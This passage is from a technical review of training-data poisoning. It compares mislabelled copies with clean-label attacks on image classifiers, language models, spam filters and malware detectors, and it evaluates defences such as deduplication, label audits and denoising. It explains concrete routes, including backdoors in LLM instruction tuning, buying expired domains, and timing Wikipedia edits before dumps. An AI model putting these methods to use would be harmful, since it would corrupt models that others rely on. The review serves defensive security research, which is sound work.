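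The success rates also mean something different from those for image classifiers. Shan and colleagues counted a generated picture as a success if an automatic classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one in the prompt, so a picture of neither a dog nor a cat would count. By this measure, the clean models already had success rates of up to 8%.

Poisoning "dog" also damaged the results for "puppy" and "husky", so the effect is much broader than a change to one probe. With 100 poisoned pictures for each concept, the average success rate was 85% for the concept itself, 76% for the closest related concepts and 5% for distant ones, which is no higher than for a clean model. The spread to related concepts helps the attacker, because a user cannot avoid the poison just by rephrasing the prompt.

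Nightshade needs a model to calculate its alterations, whereas mismatched captions need none. Its poison still worked fairly well when the attacker and the victim used different models, succeeding 72% to 90% of the time with 200 pictures, compared with 87% to 96% when they used the same one.

### What counts as a label in a language model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss for a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

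−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

When a language model is trained, every token is first a label that the model has to predict and then part of the input for predicting the tokens that follow. In "The car is outside", "car" is the label for the input "The" and part of the input for predicting "is". An attacker who replaces "car" with "ship" therefore changes one label and several inputs. Rosser and colleagues replaced words in short stories, which likewise changed both labels and inputs.

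An attacker therefore cannot change the inputs in a pretraining text without changing at least one label. A reader can still judge whether the text is plausible or true, but that is separate from whether its labels are correct.

Explicit insertion remains easy to recognise. Souly and colleagues (2025) used it when they found, as mentioned earlier, that about 250 documents can create a backdoor in models of different sizes. Their documents contain the trigger followed by the kind of output the attacker wants. This is the closest counterpart to a mislabelled example, because the model trains directly on the wrong response. The figure of 250 applies to explicit insertion and does not indicate how many inconspicuous documents an attacker would need.

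*Instruction tuning* restores part of the distinction between inputs and labels. Developers train a pretrained model on instructions paired with good responses, and the loss usually covers only the response. The instruction is the input and the response is the label, although each response token is also part of the input for the next. Models that answer questions about pictures keep a similar division. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) distinguish conventional backdoors in these models, which require changed labels, from clean-label backdoors, which use natural-looking poisoned examples and keep the original labels.

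The correctness of a response is harder to judge than that of an image label, because a request for advice has many acceptable answers, while a picture of a ship has one right label out of ten. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) calls an attack clean-label if the response is meaningful and the text is grammatical. Responses that recommend a particular brand or refuse unnecessarily can meet this standard, and the paper's attackers try to teach both behaviours. A person checking for helpfulness might reject such responses, even though they would pass a check for nonsense.

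In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) argue that terms from image classification do not fully fit models that generate text. They list clean label as one of six measures of an attack, along with success rate and efficiency, but their definition still requires a human labeller to consider every modified example correct.

If label cleanness is treated as a measure, an attack could be more or less clean. Fendley and colleagues already allow for degrees in the attacker's goal, where a score from 0 to 1 can express, for example, whether a response contains an insult. Researchers could measure labels similarly by reporting the share of poisoned responses that human reviewers accept. They would also have to report the reviewers' instructions, since checking for grammar and checking for accuracy would produce different scores.

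### Two kinds of poison in instruction tuning

Wan and colleagues define both kinds of poison for instruction tuning. Their attacker wants the model to judge any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive, even in tasks the attacker did not poison. The clean-label attack adds positive texts with the response "positive", while the mislabelling attack adds very negative texts with the same response.

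In both cases, the attacker searches existing data for texts that mention the trigger often and that a proxy model classifies as negative. The attacker rescales the number of mentions and the predicted probability of "positive" to run from 0 to 1, then scores each text by subtracting the probability from the number of mentions. The formula for the word-counting classifier uses the same two factors. The clean-label attacker can choose only from positive texts, so their poison is often mildly positive.

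Wan and colleagues trained versions of the language model T5, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and added 20 to 400 poisoned examples to five of them. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned James Bond in 13 other tasks, such as detecting insults or judging product reviews.

With mislabelled poison, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of these texts, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 mislabelled examples, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as the one with 770 million. Wan and colleagues report that the attack can work with correctly labelled poison too.

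They also describe an attacker who wants the model to produce useless output, such as a single letter, whenever the trigger appears. The poisoned examples have plainly wrong responses. In one illustration, the answer to a question about how often a prize is awarded changes from "Five years" to "James Bond". This goal would be hard to achieve with clean labels, because a correct response does not demonstrate a useless one and the attacker would have to produce the behaviour indirectly. Brand recommendations and refusals are easier to achieve, because a single response can demonstrate the behaviour and still look acceptable.

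### Rewriting responses without changing the instructions

Luo and colleagues recently tested how much the response matters. In the experiment described earlier, they left the instructions alone and replaced the responses in 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples (2.5%) with refusals drawn from 80 templates. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
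|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

"Helpful" and "harmful" refer to the influence estimates for the original examples. The advantage over random examples held in all four models, though it was small for Gemma's harmful group. The models also became somewhat more likely to decline questions they could have answered. When Luo and colleagues tried 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples on one model, the effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples, but the effects of deleting them or doubling their weight did not.

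The influence formula suggests why rewriting an example can have more effect than deleting it or doubling its weight. Deleting an example removes its gradient g_i from training, and doubling its weight adds g_i once more, so both move the model along a direction set by the original example. Rewriting replaces g_i with the gradient of a different response, which can point much more directly toward the behaviour the attacker wants. Luo and colleagues found that replacing the responses of "harmful" examples with refusals reversed the sign of their estimated influence.

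Altering the input also supplies a new gradient, but Luo and colleagues did not test this. Their study compares rewriting with reweighting, so it cannot show whether changing the response has a stronger effect than making a calculated change to the instruction. Testing that would require training another set of models on the same 1,600 examples, with altered instructions and the original responses.

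Whether the rewritten examples count as mislabelled depends on the standard. In one refusal, the writer says they cannot verify the question's premises. This is an unhelpful but meaningful response to a question with a known answer, so it would pass the test in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. To push the models toward compliance instead, Luo and colleagues used templates such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." That sentence is also meaningful, but it doesn't answer any question, and a reviewer who compared it with the instruction would probably notice.

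## Who can change labels in practice

To insert a mislabelled copy, an attacker must control both an input and its label, and few outsiders directly control both. Someone who posts a photograph online usually can't decide how a dataset builder labels it, and paid labellers don't usually choose the photographs they label. But outsiders can often influence labels without formally controlling them.

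| Who the attacker is | Control over inputs | Control over labels | What a mislabelled copy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | None | Yes, for assigned examples | The probe must be among those examples |
| Insider who can edit only the label file | None | Full | The probe must already be in the data |
| Insider who can edit the whole dataset | Full | Full | Nothing more |
| Client in federated learning | Full, for its own data | Full, for its own data | Nothing more |
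| Email user who reports spam | Full, if they also write the messages | Yes | An account that receives the message |
| Buyer of an expired web domain | Full, for pictures on that domain | None, but a choice of recorded captions | A caption for sale that fits the target label |
| Uploader to a malware-scanning service | Full | Indirect | A way to make antivirus programs mislabel the file |

### Annotators, insiders and federated clients

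A paid annotator can flip labels but can't choose the pictures. To get the car photograph into the data, the annotator would need an accomplice to post it online, and the dataset builder would then have to collect it and assign it to that annotator.

Asking several people to label each picture makes this harder still. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each one, the majority decides, and the attacker controls a share q of a large workforce. The attacker then controls at least two of the three with probability

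3q²(1 − q) + q³.

If q is 10%, this is 2.8%. Even if the builder collects 100 copies of the car photograph, only about three will get the label "ship". The other 97 or so will be labelled "car", and the model will learn the right answer from them.

An insider may have more access, but which attack is easier for them depends on which files they can edit. *Poisoned Acoustics* considers a malicious employee or a compromised annotation company that can write to part of a training pipeline. The labels are in a spreadsheet, separate from the sound recordings. Access to the spreadsheet makes it easy to flip labels but is little help with planting a trigger, which is easier with access to the recordings.

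Changing labels was enough to make the model in that simulation misclassify trucks as cars. The 48 flipped labels covered about 26% of the truck examples in the training data. When the attacker also stamped a patch on the poisoned examples, the model misclassified 94.87% of trucks whether or not they carried the patch. Making the model misclassify only one new recording would be different, because an insider with access only to the spreadsheet could not add that recording to the data.

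A client in federated learning sends back only a change to the shared model, so an attacker who controls a client can add the car photograph to its data with the label "ship" without anyone else seeing the example. Mislabelled copies are therefore realistic here, though the server dilutes their effect by combining the change with those from many honest clients. An attacker who can tamper with the client's software does not need poisoned data, because they can alter the change to the model directly. Poisoned data matters more for an attacker who can label photographs on a phone but cannot modify the app that trains on them.

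### Reports and ratings from users

Email filters take many of their labels from the public. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report that Gmail's spam filters relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Labels were scarce because many users rarely or never clicked either button.

A spammer can open Gmail accounts, send a message to them and mark it "Not Spam", supplying both the input and its label. The spammer also writes the message that will later go to everyone else, and so knows the probe in advance, which means the marked message would fully qualify as a mislabelled copy.

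Spammers have manipulated labels in this way, at least in part. Bursztein, then head of Google's anti-abuse research, reports in the overview *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report whether any of these attempts changed the filter's decisions, or whether the spammers marked exact copies of messages they planned to send. The case shows that outsiders try to poison a real system with wrong labels, but not that they did so to get a particular message through.

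Attackers can also supply false labels through ratings. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. If a model learns to judge apps from such ratings, each false rating adds a training example about the app the attacker wants it to misjudge, even though the attacker cannot alter the app itself.

When a chatbot learns from conversations, users control the text it learns from, and whoever writes that text supplies both its inputs and its labels. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which used its exchanges with Twitter users as training data. Users sent Tay racist and offensive messages, often through a "repeat after me" command, and it began to produce similar language unprompted to other people.

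### Pictures with recorded captions

Someone who buys an expired domain can serve new pictures at the web addresses in a dataset's published list, but cannot edit the captions recorded there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that the attacker has no control over captions.

This restriction is much weaker than the one on a clean-label attacker. The buyer can search the list for captions that mention ships, find which of their domains are for sale, and serve the car photograph from those addresses. In effect, the attacker makes mislabelled copies by choosing from the labels already in the dataset.

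Carlini and colleagues tested whether this kind of control was enough. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, they looked for images with suitable captions on domains that could be bought for no more than $1,000 in total. They replaced these images with poisoned ones in their own copy of the data and trained a model that matches images with text. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen image the target label 60% of the time. A second attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. The first test used one model and ten target classes, so the 60% is only a rough estimate.

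The attacker needs pictures with suitable captions as well as money. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, which is about 200,000 pictures and far more than the 1,000 in the test. But this counts all the pictures on the cheapest domains, regardless of their captions. An attacker whose target label is a common object will find plenty of suitable captions, but one whose target label is a rare bird may find none on the domains for sale.

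Three older datasets in the study pair photographs of faces with people's names. A buyer could serve their own photograph under a celebrity's name, which would put a mislabelled copy in a face-recognition system's training data.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still download these lists. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures, and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They warned the maintainers, who added the recommended integrity checks to six of the ten datasets. These checks compare a downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. Three large datasets published later had no such fingerprints.

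Researchers looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. In Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of about three million pictures, one domain matched, but its new owner was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They also searched a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

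This search was better suited to finding mislabelled copies than clean-label poison. Carlini and colleagues no longer had the original LAION-400M files, only numerical summaries of their content. Replacing a picture of a ship with one of a car would change such a summary a great deal, but adding a faint pattern to the ship picture might not change it enough to count as a modification.

Text datasets have a related weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a fixed schedule, and many language models train on those copies. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one just before its turn. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but the edit will stay in the published copy. As with Tay, the attacker controls both inputs and labels, though only for that article and only briefly.

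### Malware feeds

Malware detection is a standard example of why attackers might need clean labels. Developers often collect files from VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a file for dozens of antivirus programs to scan. They usually label a file malicious if enough of the programs flag it. Because the uploader has no direct control over the label, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) calls the clean-label approach "a de-facto necessity". *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) likewise assumes an attacker who cannot freely change labels.

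But an uploader may be able to make the antivirus programs assign the wrong label. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues do this in three steps in *Trust Under Siege*, a 2026 paper on Android apps.

1. They take a harmless app and unpack it.
2. They add a tiny file that antivirus programs already recognise as malicious, such as a 55-byte image file. The app never runs it, so it still does no harm.
3. They repack the app and upload it to VirusTotal.

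The malicious file goes in an app folder that common machine-learning detectors ignore. Antivirus programs scan the file, but a detector trained on the app uses only the features of the harmless original, now labelled "malware".

Antivirus programs flagged all 160 apps that Lan and colleagues uploaded, with an average of 13 of the 62 programs flagging each app. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps repacked without the malicious file. No program flagged any of these, so the file, rather than the repacking, triggered the detections.

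They then simulated an attack on a single app, TikTok. The attacker adds near-copies of it to the training data, each labelled "malware" and with one small difference in its features. This is almost exactly the mislabelled-copy attack, carried out by someone who controls only the files. The table shows how often five near-copies, 0.015% of the training set, made a detector classify the real TikTok as malware. The results depend on how many false alarms the operator tolerates, because a stricter limit raises the score an app needs before the detector flags it.

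| Features and type of detector | Up to 1% of harmless apps flagged | Up to 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 100% | 0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% |

At the stricter setting, the boosted trees misclassified TikTok every time once there were 500 copies, but the attack failed against the support vector machine even with 1,000. Lan and colleagues simulated this stage to avoid contaminating public data, so the experiment does not show that the near-copies would reach a real company's training set.

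Their method makes harmless software look malicious, which would suit someone who wants to damage a competitor, whereas a malware author wants malware to look harmless. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) considers both kinds of mislabelling. Its attacker submits modified files through ordinary public channels, sees which labels they receive, and leaves the mislabelled ones for developers to collect.

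Attackers have fooled labellers in practice. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) gives Microsoft's account of one incident. Between 6 March and 12 April 2013, someone inserted fragments of known malware signatures into about 300 clean files and submitted them to VirusTotal through Tor, which hides the sender's location. Many antivirus companies shared the files and began to detect them as malicious, and Microsoft's automated system produced a signature that matched clean code. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. Two of the crafted files ended up in the collection that an independent laboratory used to test antivirus products.

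Batchelder and Jia guessed that the sender was probing for weaknesses in the automation. The incident shows that an outsider can get wrong labels into data that companies share. The damage they describe was to detection signatures, so this is not a documented attack on a trained model.

A later VirusTotal case is less clear. McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files until the victim pays. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used the program metame to turn one sample into many variants whose code was 74% to 98% similar. MITRE ATLAS reports that several companies classified the variants as part of that family even though most would not run.

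MITRE ATLAS classifies this as poisoning of machine-learning training data. It is debatable whether the labels were wrong, because a broken copy of ransomware is harmless but still recognisably derived from the original. The reported effect was also on the variants' own labels, not on a model's decisions about other files.

### What 271 practitioners reported

These cases don't show how many companies are exposed. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. When asked about third-party access to their training data, 71.6% said there was none and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% reported that third parties could access both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, the access a backdoor attacker needs.

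Training data that outsiders cannot access can still come from sources that an attacker can reach. Among respondents who reported that outsiders could not access their training data, 47.1% used no data from public sources, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from them, and 10% took more than three quarters. An attacker can buy an expired domain without touching the company's own files, so a company could answer "not accessible" and still download poisoned data.

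The survey did not measure who controls labels. It had one question about access to "training data" as a whole and another about the fraction that came from public sources. A company that scrapes photographs and has its own staff label them would give the same answers as one that scrapes the captions too, but an outsider could insert mislabelled copies into the second company's data far more easily. To measure this difference, a survey would need questions about who supplies the inputs and who assigns the labels.

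Grosse and colleagues also compared the practitioners' answers with the assumptions in earlier research. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Few practitioners took that share of their data from public sources. Most used either very little public data or a great deal.

Those 16 papers describe attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Grosse and colleagues group attacks on particular test inputs with backdoors, and 20 of those 32 papers also assumed 10% to 30%. Many of the targeted attacks compared earlier need 1% or less, and Carlini and colleagues needed far less. Attacks on overall performance can also work with little poisoned data, as when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to 1% of its training messages. The mismatch is a fair criticism of much poisoning research, but it does not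 make either mislabelled copies or clean-label poison unrealistic.

The sample also has limits. About three quarters of the respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and all respondents could report only the access they knew about.

### Is a wrong label harder to get than a working alteration?

Researchers usually describe clean-label attacks as more realistic because they require no control of labels. The argument is strong when a company collects pictures from the web and pays careful people to label them. An outsider can post an altered picture of a ship and expect it to be labelled "ship", but can't expect anyone to give that label to a picture of a car. *SAGE* adds that clean-label poison is stealthier, since an inspector has no wrong label to notice.

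The argument leaves out the attacker's need for knowledge of the victim's model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that feature collision assumes complete knowledge of that model, and methods that use proxy models often fail on unfamiliar networks. An outsider may find it easier to buy a domain with the right caption than to obtain a good proxy for a secret model.

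A clean-label attack can also depend heavily on the attacker having the exact probe. This is less of a problem for spam and malware, where the attacker often writes the probe, than for a photo of a car that will be taken from an angle the attacker doesn't know.

A calculated pattern also has to still work once the picture is in the training data. Carlini and colleagues mention that pictures on the web often undergo harmless changes such as re-encoding, resizing and cropping. Any of these could weaken a faint pattern, but a picture of a car captioned "ship" would still be mislabelled. A mislabelled copy also doesn't need to look inconspicuous in a collection of 400 million pictures that no one inspects by hand.

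Keeping labels correct can also require many more examples. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes an attacker who hides one piece of malware by uploading harmless files that contain a trigger. Complete success would take a few million files. As an alternative, the paper proposes hiding the trigger in a popular code library, so that other companies' products carry it into the databases. Lan and colleagues needed only five mislabelled near-copies in some of their tests, but they had a different goal and used a much smaller dataset, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

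Automated labelling also helps the attacker because someone who uploads a file to a public scanner can see its label, discard the file if the label is correct, and try again. A clean-label attacker learns whether the poison works only after the victim has trained on it, unless tests on a proxy model happen to predict the outcome correctly.

Which attack is realistic depends mostly on where the labels come from. If trusted staff label every picture after collecting it, an outsider who wants a particular car photograph classified as a ship has little choice but to alter other pictures. If the label arrives with the picture, or comes from users or software that the attacker can fool, inserting mislabelled copies is realistic and will often be easier.

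## Which attack survives data cleaning

How stealthy a poisoning attack is depends on how the data is checked. A person who compares each picture with its label will probably notice a car labelled "ship", while a program that removes faint patterns will leave that car unchanged. Clean-label poison has a reputation for being stealthier because its labels are correct, and Abbasi and colleagues note that filtering the data works against many backdoors that use wrong labels.

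A victim may run several checks in a row, so a fair test would run all of them on both attacks. Researchers have tested most of these checks on only one attack, so the rest of the comparison has to be inferred from how each check works.

### Duplicate removal

A program can calculate a short fingerprint from the colour values of each image. Identical images have identical fingerprints, so the program can find all 100 copies of the car photograph and keep only one. Removing harmless duplicates by mistake does little damage, because one copy of each image stays in the dataset.

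Removing duplicates takes little computation and could reverse the result of the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rosser and colleagues. It would reduce their 100 mislabelled copies to one but keep the 100 altered images, which all differ from one another. A single mislabelled copy had much less effect than 100 altered images.

Near-duplicate removal compares images' internal features and groups images whose features are closer than some threshold. It might catch varied copies, such as several similar photographs of the same car, or an altered picture of a ship if the original is still in the data. A looser threshold catches more poison but also removes more legitimate pictures of the same object. There seem to be no figures for how well this works against either attack.

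A single mislabelled copy passes both kinds of duplicate removal because it repeats nothing.

### Label audits

In a label audit, the victim splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and records the probability the model gives to each label in the part left out. The victim then has a person review the examples whose labels got a very low probability, or deletes them without review.

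A single mislabelled copy should stand out in the audit. For the "ship" picture in *Truth Serum*, models that had never trained on it gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98%. Any wrong label therefore got at most 0.02%, a loss of at least 8.5. The audit would work less well on a picture of a car mislabelled "ship" if clean models already tend to make that mistake.

Identical copies complicate the audit. If the victim splits the data at random into five parts, the model that scores one copy will have trained on about 80 of the others and may have learned the wrong label from them. The victim should therefore remove duplicates first.

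The audit also has to flag the right examples. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five automated methods for picking clean images out of a poisoned CIFAR-10. The table shows what share of the 100 images chosen from the attacked class was clean.

| Images the method treats as clean | Label flipping | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, for comparison | 83.3% | 90% |
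| Close to the average image of the class | 92% | 90% |
| Close to a typical image reconstructed from the model | 93.3% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary according to a statistical test on the features | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| High loss early in training | 69.0% | 92.4% |
| Strong influence on their own loss | 72.0% | 91.7% |

No method beat random choice on both attacks. The early-loss method treats a low loss as suspicious, because networks learn many backdoor examples unusually fast. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss, so the method selects them as clean. It selected 31 mislabelled images out of 100, while random choice would have selected about 17. A normal label audit instead treats a high loss as suspicious.

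Zeng and colleagues' own method looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. It found entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks, but it is designed to find a small clean sample, not all the poison. When *SAGE* used the method's ranking to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, the discarded images included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average.

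Smutny (2025) tested the same check on both kinds of poison in a small study of handwritten digits. For each digit, a network learned to score how closely an image resembled a genuine example. Most mislabelled digits scored lower than genuine ones, but the network for the digit 4 gave real 1s and 9s higher scores than real 4s. With correctly labelled digits, the check caught every altered image only when the alterations reached 0.2 to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is at least six times the common bound of 8/255. The threshold was the average score of clean images, so the check probably flagged about half of the clean digits too.

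### Nearest neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called Deep k-NN. For each image, it finds the k training images with the closest features, and removes the image if its label is not the most common among these neighbours.

A single car labelled "ship" should fail this check because most of its neighbours are cars. Clean-label poison made by feature collision, such as an altered picture of a ship, should also fail even though its label is correct, because the attack gives it the features of a car. *SAGE* describes the method as having no advantage when attackers manipulate labels, but that should apply only if they have mislabelled much of the neighbourhood.

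Peri and colleagues caught 799 of 800 feature-collision images and wrongly removed 0.6% of the clean ones. Against the polytope attack, they caught all 510 poisoned images and wrongly removed 4.3% of the clean ones.

The check did much worse in later tests. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, used it on CIFAR-10 with 500 altered images. It found 431 of those made with Bullseye Polytope but only 31 of those made with gradient matching, and it removed 464 clean images along with the 31. In *SAGE*, it found between 19 and 219 of 500 on average, depending on the attack and ε. Gradient matching is not designed to place its images near the probe, so comparing an image with its neighbours reveals little. Peri and colleagues had warned that the check might fail against such attacks.

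Oddly, gradient matching mostly failed after this filtering. In the test by Hong and colleagues, its success rate fell from 65% to 3%, although 469 of the 500 altered images remained. Accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 86.3%, although the filter removed only 1% of the data. *SAGE* shows the same pattern. Geiping and colleagues had found that gradient matching could survive the loss of half the training data, so the filter is unlikely to explain all of these drops. The filtered and unfiltered runs probably differed in some other way, such as how the network trained. The number of poisoned images caught is therefore better evidence of how well the filter works than the drop in success is.

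Whether the check catches mislabelled copies depends on k, the number of neighbours it compares. Each of 100 identical copies has 99 neighbours at distance zero, all labelled "ship", so with k = 50 the check would keep them all. Peri and colleagues advise choosing a k more than twice the number of poisoned images, and preferably one to two times the size of a class, which is 5,000 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10. With a k that large, 99 copies could not on their own make "ship" the most common label among the neighbours. Removing duplicates first avoids the problem at any k.

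### Human review

The best evidence for the common claim comes from Zeng and colleagues, who recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies. The researchers tested 16 attacks, each with its own set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. Three labellers checked each set, looking at each image with its label and judging whether it was clean.

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
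|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | More than 86% |

The labellers flagged fewer than 14% of the clean-label poison images, which had correct labels and small alterations. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images, so they did hardly better than chance at detecting this poison.

To someone who sees one picture at a time, a mislabelled copy looks just like an image with a flipped label, so the reviewers would probably catch about 92% of single copies. They might catch a larger share of 100 identical copies, since seeing the same car labelled "ship" several times would be suspicious, but the study did not test repeated images. Varied copies would still have wrong labels, and about eight in 100 would get through.

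The false alarms make this check wasteful. At the same false-alarm rate, reviewers would flag more than 4,500 clean images in a full CIFAR-10 training set. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and people might spot both mislabelled objects and faint patterns more easily in larger images.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

*SAGE* describes a way to use the results of careful human inspection. On CIFAR-10, it starts with 22 verified training images: two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset converts every image into features. Each unverified image i then gets the score

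Σ exp(τ·s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ·s_ij),

where both sums run over the verified images j. Here s_ij is the similarity between the two images' features, and g_j is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar images. The method removes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

On average, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 altered images for feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images, or 0.5% to 1% of them. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from at least 95% to zero, and accuracy fell by about a point or less. Gradient matching's success rate fell to 5% or less, but accuracy fell by about five points, which is again too large a drop for a filter that removed under 2% of the data.

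The method was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Cleaning reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% to 94% down to 13% to 46%. None of these attackers had designed their poison to evade this defence.

Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part. If 1% of the data is poisoned and a reviewer recognises 14% of the poisoned images, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. *SAGE* assumes a forensic expert, who should do better.

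The method has not been tested on mislabelled copies. Its score is based only on the picture, not the class label. Once an expert has confirmed one copy as poisoned, identical copies should get very high scores, but correctly labelled photographs of similar cars might too.

### Augmentation and denoising

Some defences change the training images instead of removing any. *Mixup* blends two images and their labels, and *CutMix* pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) found that both can greatly weaken poisoning and backdoor attacks. In their backdoor test, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9%.

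Even ordinary flips and crops seem to weaken feature collision, but mislabelled copies worked in *Truth Serum* despite them. Mixup and CutMix would dilute the wrong label but still repeatedly pair parts of the car photograph with "ship". How much this dilution would weaken the attack is an open question.

Denoising targets the altered pixels more directly. Hong and colleagues add enough random noise to every training image to hide a faint calculated pattern. They then remove the noise with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. The labels stay the same. The amount of noise, σ, sets the strength of the defence.

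The table shows four of the seven clean-label attacks tested on CIFAR-10, each with 100 probes and up to 500 altered images. These results are for ε = 16/255 and a type of network the attacker knew. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Attack | Victim's training | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | From a pretrained network | 68.8% (93.6%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) |
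| Bullseye Polytope | From a pretrained network | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor) | From scratch | 35% (92.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 8% (73.0%) |

Hong and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in attack success to 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The loss is negligible when the victim starts from a pretrained network, but when the victim trains from scratch, accuracy falls by about six points with light denoising and about 20 points with σ = 0.25.

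Some results also fall outside the 0–16% range. When the attackers limited the overall size of each alteration instead of the change to each colour value, light denoising lowered gradient matching's success rate only from 71% to 54%, and Sleeper Agent's rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, light denoising did not reduce Bullseye Polytope's 100% success rate.

The method's mathematical guarantee covers only small total changes to the dataset. Hong and colleagues point out that attacks fail even at levels where the guarantee does not apply. The success rates in the table are therefore measurements, not guaranteed limits.

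Hong and colleagues argue that researchers have studied clean-label poisoning in "adversary-friendly settings". Attackers could change colour values by 16/255, yet a defence aimed at much smaller changes often stopped them. Hong and colleagues think current attacks make poor use of the changes they are allowed and that stronger ones may follow, so they do not conclude that clean-label poisoning is harmless.

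Their undefended tests also support the criticism. When the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker did not know, no attack succeeded in more than 10% of cases, so denoising could prevent little. Attacks on unknown networks trained from scratch succeeded more often, in 18.5% to 45.5% of cases.

None of the seven attacks used wrong labels. Light denoising should barely affect mislabelled copies, because a denoised photograph of a car still shows a car and its label is still "ship". Heavy denoising could blur the details that distinguish the probe from other cars, but nobody has measured this for mislabelled copies.

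### Limits on any example's influence

A victim can also limit how much each example affects training. Tramèr and colleagues tried *loss clipping*, which scales down any loss above a cap C before the model learns from it.

A training example's effect on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This factor is 0.99 for a mislabelled copy with p = 1% and 0.05 for a correctly labelled image with p = 95%, so the mislabelled copy has about 20 times the effect.

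With C = 1, the copy's loss shrinks from 4.6 to 1, which divides its pull by 4.6 and leaves about 0.21. The correctly labelled image has a loss of only 0.05, so the cap doesn't affect it, and the copy still pulls about four times as hard. With C = 0.001, the cap affects both images, and the copy pulls only about a fifth as hard as the correctly labelled image.

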